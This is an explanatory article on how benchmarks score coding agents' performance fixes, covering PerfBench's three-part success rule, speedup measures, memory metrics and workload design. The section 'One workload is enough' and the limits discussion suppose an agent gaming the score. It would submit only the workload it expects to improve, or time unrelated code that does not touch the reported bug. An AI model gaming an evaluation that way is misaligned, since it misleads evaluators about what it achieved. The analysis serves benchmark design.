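# How benchmarks score coding agents on performance fixes: improvement, no regressions and passing tests

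## Performance fixes and why a passing test suite cannot score them

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Developers use these agents to fix bugs and add features, and now also to make working programs run faster or use less memory. To compare agents on such performance fixes, researchers collect tasks from real software and set a rule for when an agent's change succeeds. *PerfBench* (Garg, Moghaddam and Sundaresan, 2025) requires the change to improve at least one performance measurement, make none worse and pass every unit test already in the repository. A repository is the complete set of files that make up a software project, and a unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the project's code and compares the result with the expected one.

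Unit tests alone can be enough to tell whether an ordinary bug has been fixed, but not whether a speed or memory problem has. Code with a performance bug can return correct results and pass its tests while still running too slowly or using too much memory.

### Performance bugs and performance fixes

Garg and colleagues define performance bugs as inefficiencies that "waste computational resources without causing functional failures". The program gives the right answer, but it takes too long over it or uses too much memory on the way. Here is an invented example in the programming language Python. A shop wants to know which of today's customers have bought something before, and it identifies customers by number:

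```python
def returning(today, past):
    return [c for c in today if c in past]
```

Both `today` and `past` are lists. To evaluate `c in past`, Python compares the customer number with the entries of the list one after another, until it reaches a match or the end. With 20,000 customers in each list and no overlap between them, that makes 20,000 × 20,000 = 400 million comparisons. Doubling both lists quadruples the work, which is why programmers call code like this quadratic. One extra line repairs it:

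```python
def returning(today, past):
    past = set(past)
    return [c for c in today if c in past]
```

A Python set is a hash table. Python computes a storage position from each entry, so a lookup goes almost straight to the right place however many entries the set holds. Building the set takes about 20,000 steps and looking up today's customers takes another 20,000, so about 40,000 steps replace 400 million comparisons. The result is the same list as before. A performance fix is a change like this, which reduces time or memory use without changing behaviour. A fix that saves time may use more memory, as this one does, because storing the set takes a little extra space.

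Real performance bugs are more varied. PerfBench has 81 tasks from projects on .NET, Microsoft's software platform. Garg and colleagues classify 33 of them as memory management problems. In 18 of these, the program allocates too much memory, and in the other 15 it leaks memory, meaning it fails to release memory it no longer needs. Another 14 tasks involve inefficient algorithms or data structures, as in the shop example. The rest involve parallel execution, input and output, or slow builds and tests.

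Some performance bugs are hard to separate from functional bugs. One PerfBench task starts from a user's report that QRCoder, a library for generating QR codes, crashed because it ran out of memory. Five others are deadlocks or infinite loops, in which the program may never respond. In these cases, a unit test might well fail before the fix and pass after it. No such test exists for the shop's customer list, which matters a great deal for scoring.

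### How SWE-bench scores a functional fix

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for scoring repairs to ordinary bugs. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories on GitHub. Each task is built from an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and the pull request that resolved it (a set of edits that the project's maintainers accepted). The pull request's edits to test files become the tests for the task, and the remaining edits are the human fix.

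To prepare a task, they restored the repository to its state before the pull request and added the new tests. Then they ran the tests twice, once without the human fix and once with it, and compared the two logs. Two lists come out of the comparison:

- FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that failed without the human fix and passed with it. These tests capture the bug or the missing feature.
- PASS_TO_PASS holds the tests that passed both times. They guard behaviour that already worked.

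Tests that failed both times, or that the human fix itself broke, play no part in the score.

The model receives the issue text and the code, without the new tests, and produces a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. The scoring software restores the old repository, installs it, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that cannot be applied even after an automatic repair attempt scores zero. On average, a task has about 121 tests, of which 9.1 are on the FAIL_TO_PASS list. The final score is the percentage of tasks solved.

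SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand, has lost credibility in 2026. OpenAI no longer reports scores on it because of flawed tests and models' exposure to the solutions in training, according to the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The research group Epoch AI labels the tasks "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. These problems concern particular tasks and tests, but the difficulty with performance fixes would remain even if every test were perfect.

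### Why an empty patch passes

Suppose the shop's repository contains this test:

```python
def test_returning():
    assert returning([3, 5, 8], [5, 9]) == [5]
```

The test passes with both the list and the set, so it belongs on the PASS_TO_PASS list. The same goes for any other correct test of what `returning` gives back, since the two versions return identical results for every list of customer numbers. FAIL_TO_PASS is therefore empty, and the SWE-bench rule requires only that every PASS_TO_PASS test pass. The unrepaired code already meets this requirement, because PASS_TO_PASS by construction contains only tests that passed before the fix. An agent that submitted an empty patch would get full marks, and so would an agent that made the function ten times slower, provided that no test hit a time limit.

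An empty patch fails every SWE-bench task, because Jimenez and colleagues discarded every pull request that left the test files alone or turned no test from failing to passing. The same filter removes pure performance fixes. For *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) reused the SWE-bench software but reversed the filter, looking for pull requests that mention performance and do not modify tests. They call this work "pass-to-pass" optimization because the tests pass at the start and must still pass at the end. None of the 498 resulting tasks appears in SWE-bench. For *SWE-Perf*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) also dropped the requirement for new tests, because they wanted to know whether a pull request changed execution time.

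It makes more sense to time the old code and the new code on the same machine and compare them than to add a test that fails whenever `returning` takes longer than a second. Such a test would need an input large enough for the difference to show. `test_returning` contains only five customer numbers, and on so few the set version may even be slower, because Python has to build the set first. Ma and colleagues point out that projects generally want their unit tests to run quickly and keep performance tests separate. The one-second limit is a worse problem. A fast computer might run the quadratic version within it, and a busy one might take longer than a second to run the repaired version. Even on a single machine the time changes from run to run; Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, name processor scheduling, the state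 of the cache and competition for memory bandwidth among the causes. A fix that cut the time from 40 seconds to 1.1 would also fail the test, despite being a large improvement.

### Speedup, and what it takes to measure it

Such a comparison needs a workload, which is a program or script run to measure time or memory. A workload yields a number rather than the pass or fail of a unit test. For the shop, it might be a script that produces the nightly sales report for 20,000 customers and calls `returning` as one of several steps.

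The comparison also needs a starting point. The base code is the repository as it stood before any performance fix. Running the workload on the base code and again on the patched code gives the speedup:

speedup = runtime of the base code ÷ runtime of the patched code

If the nightly report takes 12 seconds on the base code and 3 seconds after the patch, the speedup is 12 ÷ 3 = 4, meaning the report runs four times as fast. A patch that slowed the report to 15 seconds would have a speedup of 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8, and any value below 1 means the code got slower. An empty patch would have a speedup of about 1, varying slightly with noise, the variation between runs of identical code. Speedup can therefore distinguish the real fix from an empty patch, which no unit test could do.

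*FormulaCode* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio for each of its workloads, some of which measure memory instead of time. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the share of runtime saved, which for the nightly report is 1 − 3/12, or 75%. The share saved equals 1 − 1/speedup, so either score can be converted into the other, but a large difference in speedup can be a small difference in runtime saved. A speedup of 2 saves 50% of the runtime, a speedup of 10 saves 90%, and a speedup of 100 saves 99%, only nine percentage points more than a speedup of 10.

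How good a speedup of 4 is depends on how much speedup was possible. Most of these researchers therefore compare the agent's patch with a reference patch (also called a "gold patch", "expert patch" or "developer fix"), which is the fix that human developers made to the same code. If the shop's own developers had also repaired a second slow step and brought the report down to 2 seconds, their speedup would be 6, and the agent's 4 would fall short of it. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) would count the agent's patch as a failure, because it sets the pass mark at 95% of human performance. Ma and colleagues would instead give partial credit. They divide the agent's speedup by the human one to get the speedup ratio, which here is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Under their rule, an empty patch would still score 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17.

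A human reference patch is not always available. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds bottlenecks to open-source programs. It keeps a faster version hidden to check that each task is feasible and to set thresholds, but it reports speedup relative to the slow program the agent received. Liu and colleagues start with working scientific programs and have no known optimization to compare with the agent's.

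The harness is the software that applies the agent's patch, runs the workloads and the tests, and records the results. Liu and colleagues instead use "harness" for products such as Claude Code and Codex, which connect a model to files and commands. Those products are part of the agent and separate from the scoring software.

The word "benchmark" is also ambiguous. AI researchers use it for a set of tasks with a scoring rule for agents, such as PerfBench, while .NET developers use it for a small timing program, typically one that uses the BenchmarkDotNet library. Garg and colleagues use both senses. Their success rule requires better performance on "at least one benchmark", which here means at least one timing program. "Evaluation suite" is a safer name for the set of tasks, and "workload" for the timing program.

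### Seven evaluation suites

The seven suites in the table date from May 2025 to November 2026. The table is not exhaustive. For example, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) introduces MicroPerf-Bench, which has 65 tasks in systems built from many small cooperating services. All seven suites in the table require the patched program to pass some kind of correctness check, but they differ in how they measure improvement and in whether an agent must reach a fixed target.

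| Suite | Source | First posted | Tasks | Language or field | Success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | Shetty and colleagues | May 2025 | 102 | Python, C, Cython and others | Correct, and at least 95% of human performance |
| SWE-Perf | He and colleagues | July 2025 | 140 | Python | Patch applies, tests pass; score is the statistically supported runtime saving |
| PerfBench | Garg and colleagues | September 2025 | 81 | C# on .NET | At least one workload better, none worse, existing tests pass |
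| SWE-fficiency | Ma and colleagues | November 2025 | 498 | Python, data science and scientific computing | Tests pass; score is speedup relative to the reference patch |
| FormulaCode | Sehgal and colleagues | March 2026 | 957 | Python, scientific | Passes every test the base code passes; score compares speedup with the human expert's |
| PERFOPT-Bench | Cui and colleagues | July 2026 | 12 | C | Hidden tests pass; score is speedup, with an audit for shortcuts |
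| Accelerate Bench | Liu and colleagues | November 2026 | 32 | Scientific and supercomputing applications | Correct; score is the share of runtime saved |

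## The three-part success rule in PerfBench

Garg and colleagues count a PerfBench task as solved if at least one workload improves, no other workload regresses in performance and the existing tests pass. A workload regresses if it runs slower or uses more memory after the patch than before it. The agent does not have to reach a target speedup or match the human fix. The success rate is the percentage of tasks solved.

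The rule is easier to examine in symbols. Let W be the set of workloads. For each workload w in W, let b(w) be its cost on the base code and p(w) its cost on the patched code, where cost means time or memory and lower is better. A patch succeeds if

```
p(w) < b(w)   for at least one w in W, and
p(w) ≤ b(w)   for every w in W, and
every existing unit test passes.
```

Economists call a change that meets the first two conditions a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. Under this rule, gains can't offset losses. A patch fails if it makes nine workloads ten times faster but a tenth workload slightly slower, or if it makes all ten faster but breaks one test.

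### What each condition keeps out

An empty patch slows nothing down and breaks nothing, so only the demand for an improvement keeps it out.

The ban on regressions covers a fix's side effects on other workloads. Suppose the shop calls `returning` in two places: in the nightly report, with 20,000 of today's customers, and at the checkout, with the one customer who is paying. For a single customer, the original version reads through the list of past customers at most once, which is faster than building a set from all 20,000. The fix might therefore cut the nightly report from 12 seconds to 3 but raise each checkout lookup from 0.2 milliseconds to 0.5. Most shops would accept that trade-off, but the rule rejects the fix if both workloads are in W, because a gain in one workload can't offset a slowdown in another. The condition is meant to reject patches that make the checkout seriously slower,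 and it would reject those too.

Without the unit tests, the best possible patch would be this one:

```python
def returning(today, past):
    return []
```

It does almost no work, so every workload that calls it gets faster. `test_returning` checks for the answer `[5]` and fails immediately. An agent could introduce the same kind of error unintentionally, for instance with a cache that returns out-of-date results or a loop that stops one entry too early.

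### From a GitHub issue to a verdict

To find tasks, Garg and colleagues searched the histories of about 1,200 .NET repositories for commits (recorded changes) with words such as "slow", "memory" or "latency". They kept commits that referred to an issue, changed at least one C# file and compiled before and after the change. Two experienced .NET developers then independently checked that each commit fixed a performance problem. The resulting 81 tasks come from 32 repositories. Half the human fixes change 60 lines or more, in repositories that typically contain hundreds of files.

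One of the tasks is the QRCoder out-of-memory crash mentioned earlier. The user's report includes a stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. The trace leads to `BinaryStringToBitBlockList`, which cuts the QR code's binary data into blocks. The agent receives this report and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, inside a container (an isolated environment) with the right version of .NET. Garg and colleagues delete the project's git history so that the agent can't look up the developers' solution there.

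The agent has to change the code and also write the workloads that will judge the change. It must write them with BenchmarkDotNet. For QRCoder, an agent might write something like this invented example:

```csharp
[MemoryDiagnoser]
public class LongText
{
    private readonly string text = new string('A', 2000);

    [Benchmark]
    public QRCodeData Generate() =>
        new QRCodeGenerator().CreateQrCode(text, QRCodeGenerator.ECCLevel.L);
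}
```

The line `[Benchmark]` marks the operation to time, here generating a QR code from 2,000 letters, and `[MemoryDiagnoser]` adds memory measurements. A much shorter text would use little memory, but one long enough to reproduce the crash would stop the workload on the base code, leaving no "before" figure to compare with.

When the agent finishes, the harness separates the agent's workloads from the agent's changes to the library. It runs the workloads on the base code, the code with the agent's change and the code with the developers' change. It also runs the repository's unit tests. For each workload, BenchmarkDotNet prints a table row with the average time, the spread of the individual timings and the memory allocated, and the harness reads its measurements from this table.

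A pull request to QRCoder by the developer Shane32 (2024) includes two such tables for a different optimization from the one in PerfBench. Combined, they look like this:

| Workload | Time before | Time after | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreateQRCode | 97.11 µs | 71.73 µs | 9.3 KB | 7.27 KB |
| CreateQRCodeLong | 1,679.91 µs | 1,314.42 µs | 39.24 KB | 33.31 KB |
| CreateQRCodeLongest | 14,336.49 µs | 7,216.75 µs | 88.35 KB | 79.74 KB |

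The new code does better in all six comparisons, with speedups of about 1.35, 1.28 and 1.99 and somewhat lower memory use in every row. If the unit tests also pass, the change succeeds under any interpretation of the rule.

Results are harder to judge when a workload is measured on both speed and memory, because a fix can improve one and worsen the other. In the shop example, changing the list to a set makes the nightly report faster but increases its memory use. The definition of success rules out regressions on "other benchmarks", which, read literally, allows higher memory use on the same workload that got faster. If each measurement counts separately, the fix fails.

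Neither the paper nor the README that Garg and colleagues published with the tasks gives a numerical threshold for "improves" or "regresses". In Shane32's first table, the timings of the longest workload have a standard deviation of about 32 microseconds. Suppose another patch raised the average from 14,336 to 14,350 microseconds, an increase of 0.1% and less than half a standard deviation. If the rule is taken literally, the patch fails because p(w) is greater than b(w), even though the difference is probably noise. A fall of the same size would count as an improvement, so an empty patch could succeed by chance.

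Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) do publish a threshold in *Merged, Not Measured*, a study of performance fixes that coding agents submitted to real projects. They credited a fix with an improvement only if it reduced median resource use by at least 5% and the difference passed a statistical test.

### One workload is enough

If the agent writes only one workload and its patch makes that workload faster, the patch automatically meets the ban on regressions, because there are no other workloads to check. The three-part rule then requires only that the agent's own workload runs faster and the old tests still pass.

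More workloads can help an agent only until one of them improves. After that, each additional workload either leaves the verdict unchanged or turns a success into a failure, and noise can cause that failure even when the patch is harmless. An agent that wanted the highest score would therefore submit only the workload it was most sure would improve. In the shop example, an agent that times only the nightly report succeeds with the set, while a more careful agent that submits the same patch but also times the checkout fails.

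The problem is not confined to invented shops. Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 agent-written fixes that the projects had accepted and ran each at three workload sizes. Eight were slower than the base code at one of the sizes. A fix to the library java-util replaced a step-by-step search with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to look through. It ran 9% slower on four keys and 4.8 times as fast on 600. With only the 600-key workload, this fix would meet PerfBench's two performance conditions, and with both workloads it would not. (The new search also missed a key inserted in descending order, a fault that no timing would reveal.)

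There is little reason to suspect that the agents in the PerfBench experiment chose workloads strategically, because their published instructions do not explain the scoring rule. But an agent that writes one workload instead of five to save effort gets the same advantage as one that does so to improve its score. The ban on regressions would have a more definite meaning if W were the same for every agent, as it is in suites that supply the workloads.

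### The 2025 results

Garg and colleagues tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with two language models. They also built a modified version, OpenHands-Perf-Agent, with instructions and tools for performance work.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GPT-4.1 | 1 of 81 (1.2%) | 47.2 | $15.42 |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 81 (3.7%) | 62.3 | $7.92 |
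| OpenHands-Perf-Agent | GPT-4.1 | 12 of 81 (14.8%) | 84.3 | $23.08 |
| OpenHands-Perf-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 of 81 (19.7%) | 49.0 | $5.03 |

The modified agent's successful fixes typically cut memory allocation by more than 20%. Most reductions in processor time were between 0 and 40%. In one of the larger successes, the agent replaced a list search in the testing library NUnit with a hash-based lookup, much like the repair to the shop's code. The workload then allocated 84% less memory and used 70% less processor time. Garg and colleagues caution that each such figure applies to one isolated piece of code, and that what a user notices depends on how often the application runs that code.

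With Claude Sonnet 4, the modified agent did best on input, output and data conversion, where it solved 4 of the 12 tasks. It solved 6 of the 33 tasks on memory management. These groups are small, so one more or one fewer success among the 12 would change the rate by about eight percentage points.

Garg and colleagues presented PerfBench at a workshop of the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026, and the abstract still gives success rates of about 3% and 20%. *JETO-Bench* (2026), a paper on a similar benchmark for Java, also cites the 3% figure. That figure is slightly confusing because the PerfBench paper's introduction attributes it to GPT-4.1, while the results table lists 1.2% for that model.

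Both models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. On other suites, Chen and colleagues found that for 449 of 450 tasks, at least one of ten public submissions beat the base code. That standard is much easier than PerfBench's because it takes the best of ten submissions and requires only some gain. Still, it would be surprising if current agents solved only a fifth of the PerfBench tasks.

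### Better fixes, or fixes that the harness could score

With Claude Sonnet 4, the modified agent solved 13 more tasks than the plain one. Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement to having the agent benchmark its own fix. They may be right, but the experiment does not establish this, because in PerfBench the agent uses the workload's results to check whether its change worked, and the harness uses them to score the change.

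The plain agent's instructions were to write a script that reproduces the error, fix the code and run the script again. They did not mention BenchmarkDotNet. The modified agent's instructions were to create BenchmarkDotNet workloads with memory figures, run them, change the code and confirm that the figures had improved. The modified agent also had a tool that cut BenchmarkDotNet's output to the summary table. A single run can print more than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), and the tool removed over 90% of them.

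Suppose the plain agent repaired QRCoder perfectly and used its own script to confirm that the crash was gone, but wrote no BenchmarkDotNet workload. W would be empty, so no workload could improve and the task would count as a failure. The results table doesn't report how many attempts included a usable workload, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

Among 1,259 performance fixes that coding agents made in real projects, Qi and colleagues found a performance test or benchmark in only 140, or 11%. If the plain agent had included them at the same rate, the harness could have scored only about 9 of its 81 attempts, and 3 successes out of 9 would be a better rate than the modified agent's 16 out of 81. This is only a guess, because the 1,259 fixes come from other agents and many programming languages, and an agent may have timed its change with a script that it later deleted. But it shows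 that missing workloads alone could account for the whole gap between the two agents.

There is also evidence that measuring leads to better fixes. Of the 30 accepted fixes that Qi and colleagues rebuilt, nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. An agent that times its change may notice this and try something else. The plain agent, OpenHands, also scored low on GSO, where it solved 4.9% of the tasks according to *JETO-Bench*. GSO does not require the agent to supply the workload on which it is scored, so missing workloads cannot explain that result. However, GSO is harder in another way, because a fix must reach 95% of human performance.

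Running the plain agent's 81 patches on the modified agent's workloads could separate the two effects. The harness already runs each agent's workloads on the developers' fix, so it would only need to run them on one more patch per task. If many of the plain agent's failures turned into successes, it would show that the extra instructions had mostly made existing fixes scorable. The comparison would still slightly favour the modified agent, because it could adjust its code until those workloads improved. For now, the 13 extra tasks are good evidence that agents in 2025 needed to be told to write BenchmarkDotNet workloads, but much weaker evidence that they wrote better fixes once told.

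### Acknowledged limits and a disputed reply

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can succeed without fixing the reported problem. In QRCoder, an agent could leave the memory crash unfixed, speed up the code that draws the finished image and write a workload that only draws images. That workload would improve, the old tests would pass and the task would count as solved. They point out that the optimization may be useful, but it does not show that the agent understood the reported bug. They suggest that a language model might one day judge whether a fix addresses the right cause.

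An easier check is to run the agent's workload on the developers' fix. If the fix doesn't improve the result, the workload probably misses the reported problem. In the drawing example, the developers fixed memory use, so the drawing time would stay the same, showing that the workload tests something else. The harness collects the measurements needed for this check, but the definition of success does not use them.

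Garg and colleagues also consider the opposite error, in which a good fix can fail because the agent wrote a poor workload for it. They think this is less of a concern because BenchmarkDotNet workloads are relatively easy for today's language models to write, and easier than unit tests. They argue that writing a unit test requires understanding the code and the cases that could break it, whereas a workload is just a measuring tool.

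They have a point about the mechanics, since BenchmarkDotNet's documentation says users don't need to be experienced performance engineers. But the mechanics still cause some trouble. skills.sh's *microbenchmarking*, a guide for AI agents that write these workloads, warns of common failures and attributes them to models' outdated assumptions about how the library behaves.

Choosing what to run is harder, and here the reply is weak. To pick an input that exposes a slow path, an agent has to know which path is slow and why, the same kind of understanding that a good unit test requires. Agents often fail to pick such an input, and 49 of the 140 fixes in which Qi and colleagues found a performance test or benchmark used only a toy workload. A toy workload for the shop, with as few customers as `test_returning`, would run and produce results, but it could well show the correct repair as a slowdown.

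## What is measured, and who writes the workload

Under PerfBench's rule, a fix must improve performance on at least one workload, but performance could mean elapsed time, CPU time, total memory allocated, peak memory use or memory still held after the work is done. A fix can improve one of these measures and worsen another, so the choice of measure can determine whether the fix passes, regardless of the workload.

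### Elapsed time and processor time

Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, is the time between the start and end of a workload. Processor time is the total time that processor cores spend working on the program. Waiting for a disk or a network adds only to elapsed time. Two cores working side by side for one second add one second of elapsed time and two seconds of processor time.

Suppose a developer splits the shop's 12-second nightly report across four cores. The report now takes 3.5 seconds, but dividing the work and combining the results adds processing, so the four cores are busy for 14 seconds in total. The speedup is 12 ÷ 3.5, or about 3.4, in elapsed time, but 12 ÷ 14, or about 0.86, in processor time, which is a regression. The choice of clock matters for PerfBench, where four tasks involve faulty parallel code, five involve asynchronous code (which starts a slow operation and does other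 work in the meantime) and two involve network traffic. In many of these tasks the program is probably waiting, and processor time would not reflect the problem.

Benchmarks usually measure elapsed time. This is the default in airspeed velocity (asv), a tool that NumPy, pandas and other Python projects use to track their performance. According to asv's *Writing benchmarks*, developers can switch a workload to processor time, which leaves out child processes and adds up the time of all cores. A patch that moved the report's calculations into a child process could therefore bring the measured time close to zero without reducing the work done. Ma and colleagues measure elapsed time with Python's `timeit` module because the developers whose fixes they collected use it in their own pull requests. Garg and colleagues label PerfBench's time savings "CPU", but their figures are best read as elapsed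 time because the average in BenchmarkDotNet's table is elapsed time per call.

What is measured also depends on when timing starts. BenchmarkDotNet first runs a workload several times as a warm-up and starts timing only after its run time has settled. Ma and colleagues keep any warm-up the original developer used but add none. In Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues count time saved in process startup and library imports. A fix that halves a library's load time would therefore earn credit there but would not show up in an ordinary BenchmarkDotNet workload.

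### Allocated, peak and retained memory

Imagine that the shop also runs a server that produces sales reports on request. Each report needs 10 MB of memory, and the server releases nearly all of it afterwards. But it keeps 10 KB from every report in a list that no other part of the program reads. This is a memory leak, and three measurements give very different pictures of it:

- Allocated memory per operation is everything the program requests while producing one report, however soon it gives the memory back. Here it is 10 MB.
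- Peak memory is the most that the program holds at any one moment. For the first report, this is also about 10 MB.
- Retained memory is what the program still holds after the work is done. It is 10 KB after one report and 1 GB after 100,000.

Allocated and peak memory can differ widely even without a leak. If the server built each report from 1,000 pieces of 10 KB and released each piece before requesting the next, it would still allocate 10 MB per report, but its peak memory would be about 10 KB.

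BenchmarkDotNet's memory diagnoser, which PerfBench's modified agent had instructions to use, reports the bytes allocated per operation and the number of garbage collections per 1,000 operations. A garbage collection is a pass in which .NET finds and reclaims memory that the program can no longer reach. The diagnoser counts only memory that .NET manages in this way, not native memory, which a program requests directly from the operating system. According to BenchmarkDotNet's documentation, the diagnoser is 99.5% accurate, so allocation figures vary much less between runs than times do. They suit the 18 PerfBench tasks in which a program allocates too much memory.

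asv's peak-memory workloads record the largest amount of physical memory that the whole process occupies, including memory used to prepare the test data. Suppose the preparation loads 2 GB of sales records and the operation then needs another 500 MB. A fix that eliminated those 500 MB entirely would lower the peak from 2.5 GB to 2 GB, an improvement of only 20%. asv has another type of memory workload, still experimental, that measures the size of an object the workload returns. It would show that a customer table had become more compact, but not how much temporary memory the program used to build it.

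Sehgal and colleagues take FormulaCode's workloads from asv, and each workload measures one quantity. A memory saving therefore counts only if the project's developers wrote a memory workload for that part of the code.

### Why a leak fix can look like no fix

A developer repairs the report server by removing the list of past reports. The server still needs 10 MB while it works on each report, so the allocation per operation doesn't change. How much the peak memory falls depends on how long the workload runs. Over ten reports, it falls from about 10.1 MB to 10 MB, a 1% difference that is easy to miss. Over 100,000 reports, it falls from about 1,010 MB to 10 MB.

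BenchmarkDotNet's documentation has a real example, with two pairs of workloads that do the same job with and without a leak of native memory:

| Workload | Average time | Managed memory allocated | Native memory allocated | Native memory leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllocHGlobalWithLeaks | 103.50 ns | none | 80 B | 80 B |
| AllocHGlobal | 79.91 ns | none | 80 B | none |
| BitmapWithLeaks | 73,456 ns | 177 B | 13,183 B | 11,615 B |
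| Bitmap | 91,590 ns | 180 B | 12,624 B | none |

Here, the leaking version in each pair stands for the base code and the other for the patched code. In the first pair, both versions allocate 80 bytes, and only the last memory column shows the repair. In the second pair, the patched version allocates three more bytes of managed memory and has a longer average time, but the time difference is not meaningful because the patched version's margin of error is larger than its average. A harness that compared only time and managed memory, and ignored the margin of error, would record two regressions and no improvement for a patch that stopped a leak of more than 11 KB per call.

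The two native-memory columns come from a separate profiler that runs only on Windows and needs administrator rights. If the report server ran on .NET, even that profiler would not help, because the leaked memory would be managed rather than native.

BenchmarkDotNet also calls a workload repeatedly until the average is accurate enough, so the program may run out of memory first if every call leaks. In such cases the tool prints a message advising the developer to redesign the workload and "remove the side-effects". That is good advice for timing a function, but in these tasks the side effect is the leak that the agent is supposed to fix.

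A leak fix can still show up indirectly in timings, because a long run may get faster when the garbage collector has fewer surviving objects to check. A direct test would produce 10,000 reports, force a garbage collection and count the objects that remain. asv makes this fairly easy because a workload can return any number, and its documentation gives the number of objects tracked by Python's garbage collector as an example.

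Garg and colleagues do not say how many of the 15 leaks their agents fixed. But the successful fixes typically reduced allocations, which suggests that few of them were purely leak fixes.

### When the base code never finishes

Another five PerfBench tasks involve infinite loops or deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. If the workload reproduces the problem, the base code never finishes, so the speedup is undefined because there is no base runtime to divide by the patched runtime.

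A time limit doesn't really solve this, because the minimum speedup then depends on the limit. If the harness stops the base code after 10 minutes and the patched code takes 2 seconds, the speedup is at least 300x. With a one-hour limit, the same fix scores at least 1,800x. An agent could choose an input that avoids the hang, but then the workload would miss the bug and a correct fix might show no gain.

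Leaks and hangs account for 20 of PerfBench's 81 tasks, and for these the time and allocation columns are a poor basis for deciding whether the agent fixed the reported problem. It would be better to score hangs like ordinary bugs, with a test that must finish within, say, a minute. Such a limit is too crude to detect a moderate speedup, but it works well for code that would otherwise never finish.

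### Workloads from the agent, the unit tests or a model

Besides the quantity to measure, someone has to choose the code to run and the data to run it on. In PerfBench, the agent chooses both, and its choices can make a good fix fail or a poor fix pass. BenchmarkDotNet handles much of the mechanics, but according to its documentation, users "still should know how to design benchmark experiments".

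SWE-Perf avoids this dependence on the agent by timing unit tests that the repository already contains. Nobody has to write anything new, and the agent can't choose an input that favors its change. But unit tests usually run on small inputs, and on one as small as the input in `test_returning`, the set brings no gain. If the shop's code already used a set, replacing it with a list might even make the test faster, although the nightly report would become four times slower. Setup can also take up most of a test's runtime, leaving little for the code that the agent improved. This is partly why SWE-Perf's signal is weak.

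Shetty and colleagues used a language model to write GSO's performance tests. According to Ma and colleagues, the agent receives a script that checks whether its program still gives the right results, and the harness later runs performance tests that the agent has not seen. Hiding these tests makes it harder to tailor a patch to one particular input, but a good fix can score poorly if they concentrate on a case that the agent had little reason to consider.

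Another risk is that a model-written workload may barely run the slow code. Suppose the human fix makes that code five times as fast but speeds up the workload by a factor of only 1.02. An empty patch, with a speedup of 1, would then reach 1 ÷ 1.02, or 98%, of the human speedup and pass GSO's 95% threshold. A suite can prevent this by dropping every task in which the human fix doesn't clearly speed up the workload.

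### Workloads written by people

Ma and colleagues wrote SWE-fficiency's workloads by hand. Two of them first worked through five examples together to agree on a standard, then read the description, code and discussion of 1,041 candidate pull requests. Where possible, they adapted a timing script that the pull request's author had posted. The work took about 200 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per candidate. Both annotators approved each workload, and the harness ran it with and without the human fix. They kept a task only if the fix reduced the average runtime by more than two standard deviations. The 498 remaining workloads average 25 lines of code and 4.5 seconds of runtime.

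Each SWE-fficiency task has one workload, which the agent can read and run, so every agent has the same clear goal. But the annotators wrote the workload to show the improvement from the human fix. An agent would get no credit for removing a bottleneck outside the workload, even one equally important to users. A bad patch can also score better by relying on details of the visible workload, such as the exact shape of its arrays, which may not hold for other users. Ma and colleagues defend the single workload by pointing out that maintainers often accept fixes for one kind of input. For instance, one merged NumPy change speeds up operations on small arrays but makes those on large arrays somewhat slower.

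FormulaCode's tasks have an average of 265 workloads each, and one has 1,364. The projects' own developers wrote them to watch for slowdowns over the life of the project. The agent can see all the workloads, but tailoring a patch to 265 of them is much harder than tailoring it to one. But they cover only about 41% of the code on average, so a patch could slow down much of the rest unnoticed.

A good fix can also barely raise the average when there are so many workloads. Sehgal and colleagues combine a task's speedups with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n values and takes the nth root. If a fix makes 5 of 265 workloads ten times as fast and leaves the other 260 alone, the overall speedup is 10^(5/265), or about 1.04. The human experts reached only 1.10 on the tasks used to test agents. Their fixes can still be important, because a user who depends on one of the faster workloads gets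 the full benefit.

### Whole applications as workloads

In Accelerate Bench, the workload is a complete scientific program, such as SU2, which simulates the flow of air around a wing section. Liu and colleagues decide which stages to time. For GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules, they time the simulation but not building the program or preparing its input. For a text-generation task, they time everything from loading the model to saving a checkpoint and recovering from it in a new process.

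The agent can test its program any number of times within eight hours, usually on two public inputs. The final score comes from about four private inputs. In most tasks, these include the public inputs and new ones, which are often larger. For SU2, the new inputs use other air speeds and wing angles. The agent can therefore practise on realistic inputs, but it gains little from a change that works only on those.

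This method gives very little credit for a good fix to a minor part of the program. The total can also improve when a patch makes part of the program slower. Suppose a program has two stages of 50 seconds each, and a patch cuts the first to 10 seconds but lengthens the second to 70. The total falls from 100 seconds to 80, but anyone who mainly needs the second stage is worse off.

The total also includes gains that have little to do with the code. Liu and colleagues ran one version of GROMACS with different build and runtime settings and got speedups from 0.29 to 2.12. Better settings help people with similar computers but may not help on other machines.

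### Can a model write the workload?

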